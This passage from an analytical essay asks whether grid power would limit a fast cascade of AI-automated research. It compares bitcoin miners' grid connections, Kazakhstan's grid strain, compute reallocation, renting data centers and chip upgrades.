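Shutdowns did little to get miners connected sooner, so this argument, though partly right, gives them too much credit. Building wherever power lines had spare capacity helped miners most. AI companies can do the same, as they did at Abilene. They have less need than most businesses to be near their customers, especially for training and research. They could also split a large project across several sites. In a 2025 report, Epoch AI outlines a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart,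 although it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

A pessimist would say that miners took the easiest grid connections. Rockdale had one smelter, and two mines have taken its connection. Core Scientific paid $1 million per megawatt for a connection at Muskogee that a miner would once have expected to get almost free. Miners also added little load relative to the grid. If 76 GW is 10% of American peak demand, the 2.8 GW they added in 2021 was less than 0.4% of that peak. Any large grid can absorb that much without much trouble, so it is weak evidence about adding 50 or 100 GW.

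The point about scale is right. The point about spare connections is right about particular places, but it implies that AI's power use should have been harder to expand than mining's, and it has grown several times faster. Some of that growth relied on gas turbines and new lines, which miners seldom paid for, so money can evidently make up for some of the luck of finding spare connections.

Kazakhstan is the better warning about scale. Its miners added about a gigawatt in a year to a grid with a winter peak of 15.9 GW, or roughly 6%. American data centers are adding 8 to 11 GW a year, between 1% and 1.5% of national peak demand. Kazakhstan's experience suggests that a grid can connect load several times faster, relative to its size, than the United States is doing now, but may then have to cut off the new customers in January. An American cascade that doubled or tripled the present pace would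 come closer to Kazakhstan's rate. Whether it also led to cutoffs would depend largely on whether the new sites could switch off at the peak, as Norris and colleagues assume.

Bitcoin mining shows that a large customer can sometimes get grid power without waiting many years, but AI's own record since 2024 is a better guide to how fast a whole industry can grow.

### A cascade on existing chips

New electricity matters less if the cascade comes from better software, because AI systems could do the research on chips that are already running. In the bottleneck model from the start of the argument, the ceiling on the pace of software progress rises in proportion to computing power. Mining's pace would add 10% to the world's AI power in a year. If ρ, which measures how easily research labor can replace computing power, is −0.2, that addition raises the ceiling from 32 times today's pace to about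 35, or 36 if the new sites get chips that are 40% more efficient. If ρ is −0.5, the ceiling rises from 4 times today's pace to about 4.5. The ceiling depends far more on ρ than on the new electricity, which raises it by roughly a tenth in either case.

A company could also get more computing for research without waiting for a utility. According to Epoch AI, AI's power use in 2025 was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. With that mix, a company could immediately double its experimental computing by moving half of its training and half of its inference to experiments. It would lose revenue and annoy its customers. It couldn't give up all its training, because a better training method is of little use until someone trains a model with it. It would also need inference to run the automated researchers. Still, doubling is much more than the few percent that new connections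 would add in the same few months.

Renting is another quick source of computing. The five AI developers with the most computing probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of what was operating. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so this one contract added up to 30% to that amount, with the power already connected. Renting doesn't increase the world's total computing, but a cascade inside one company can happen without that increase.

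A company could also expand computing at its existing sites, without a new grid connection, by replacing its oldest chips. At an efficiency gain of 40% a year, a chip three years newer does about 2.7 times as much work on the same electricity. The newer racks might need better cooling, though, and the company would still have to get the chips.

Electricity could matter again because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies already use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Many ideas can be tested on small models, and a company short of power would have good reason to look for methods that need less computing. But some improvements work only on large models, and others look good on small models but fail on large ones. If the important discoveries have to be tested on large models, automated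 researchers could produce thousands of promising ideas a day and still have to wait for the few clusters large enough to test them, which is roughly what a strongly negative ρ means in practice.

A company in that position would want more clusters, which would require chips as well as power. Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, about as long as building a very large data center. If the cascade lasted a year or two, the chips and sites would both come mostly from orders placed before it began, and faster grid connections would help only to the extent that finished chips were idle for lack of a powered site.
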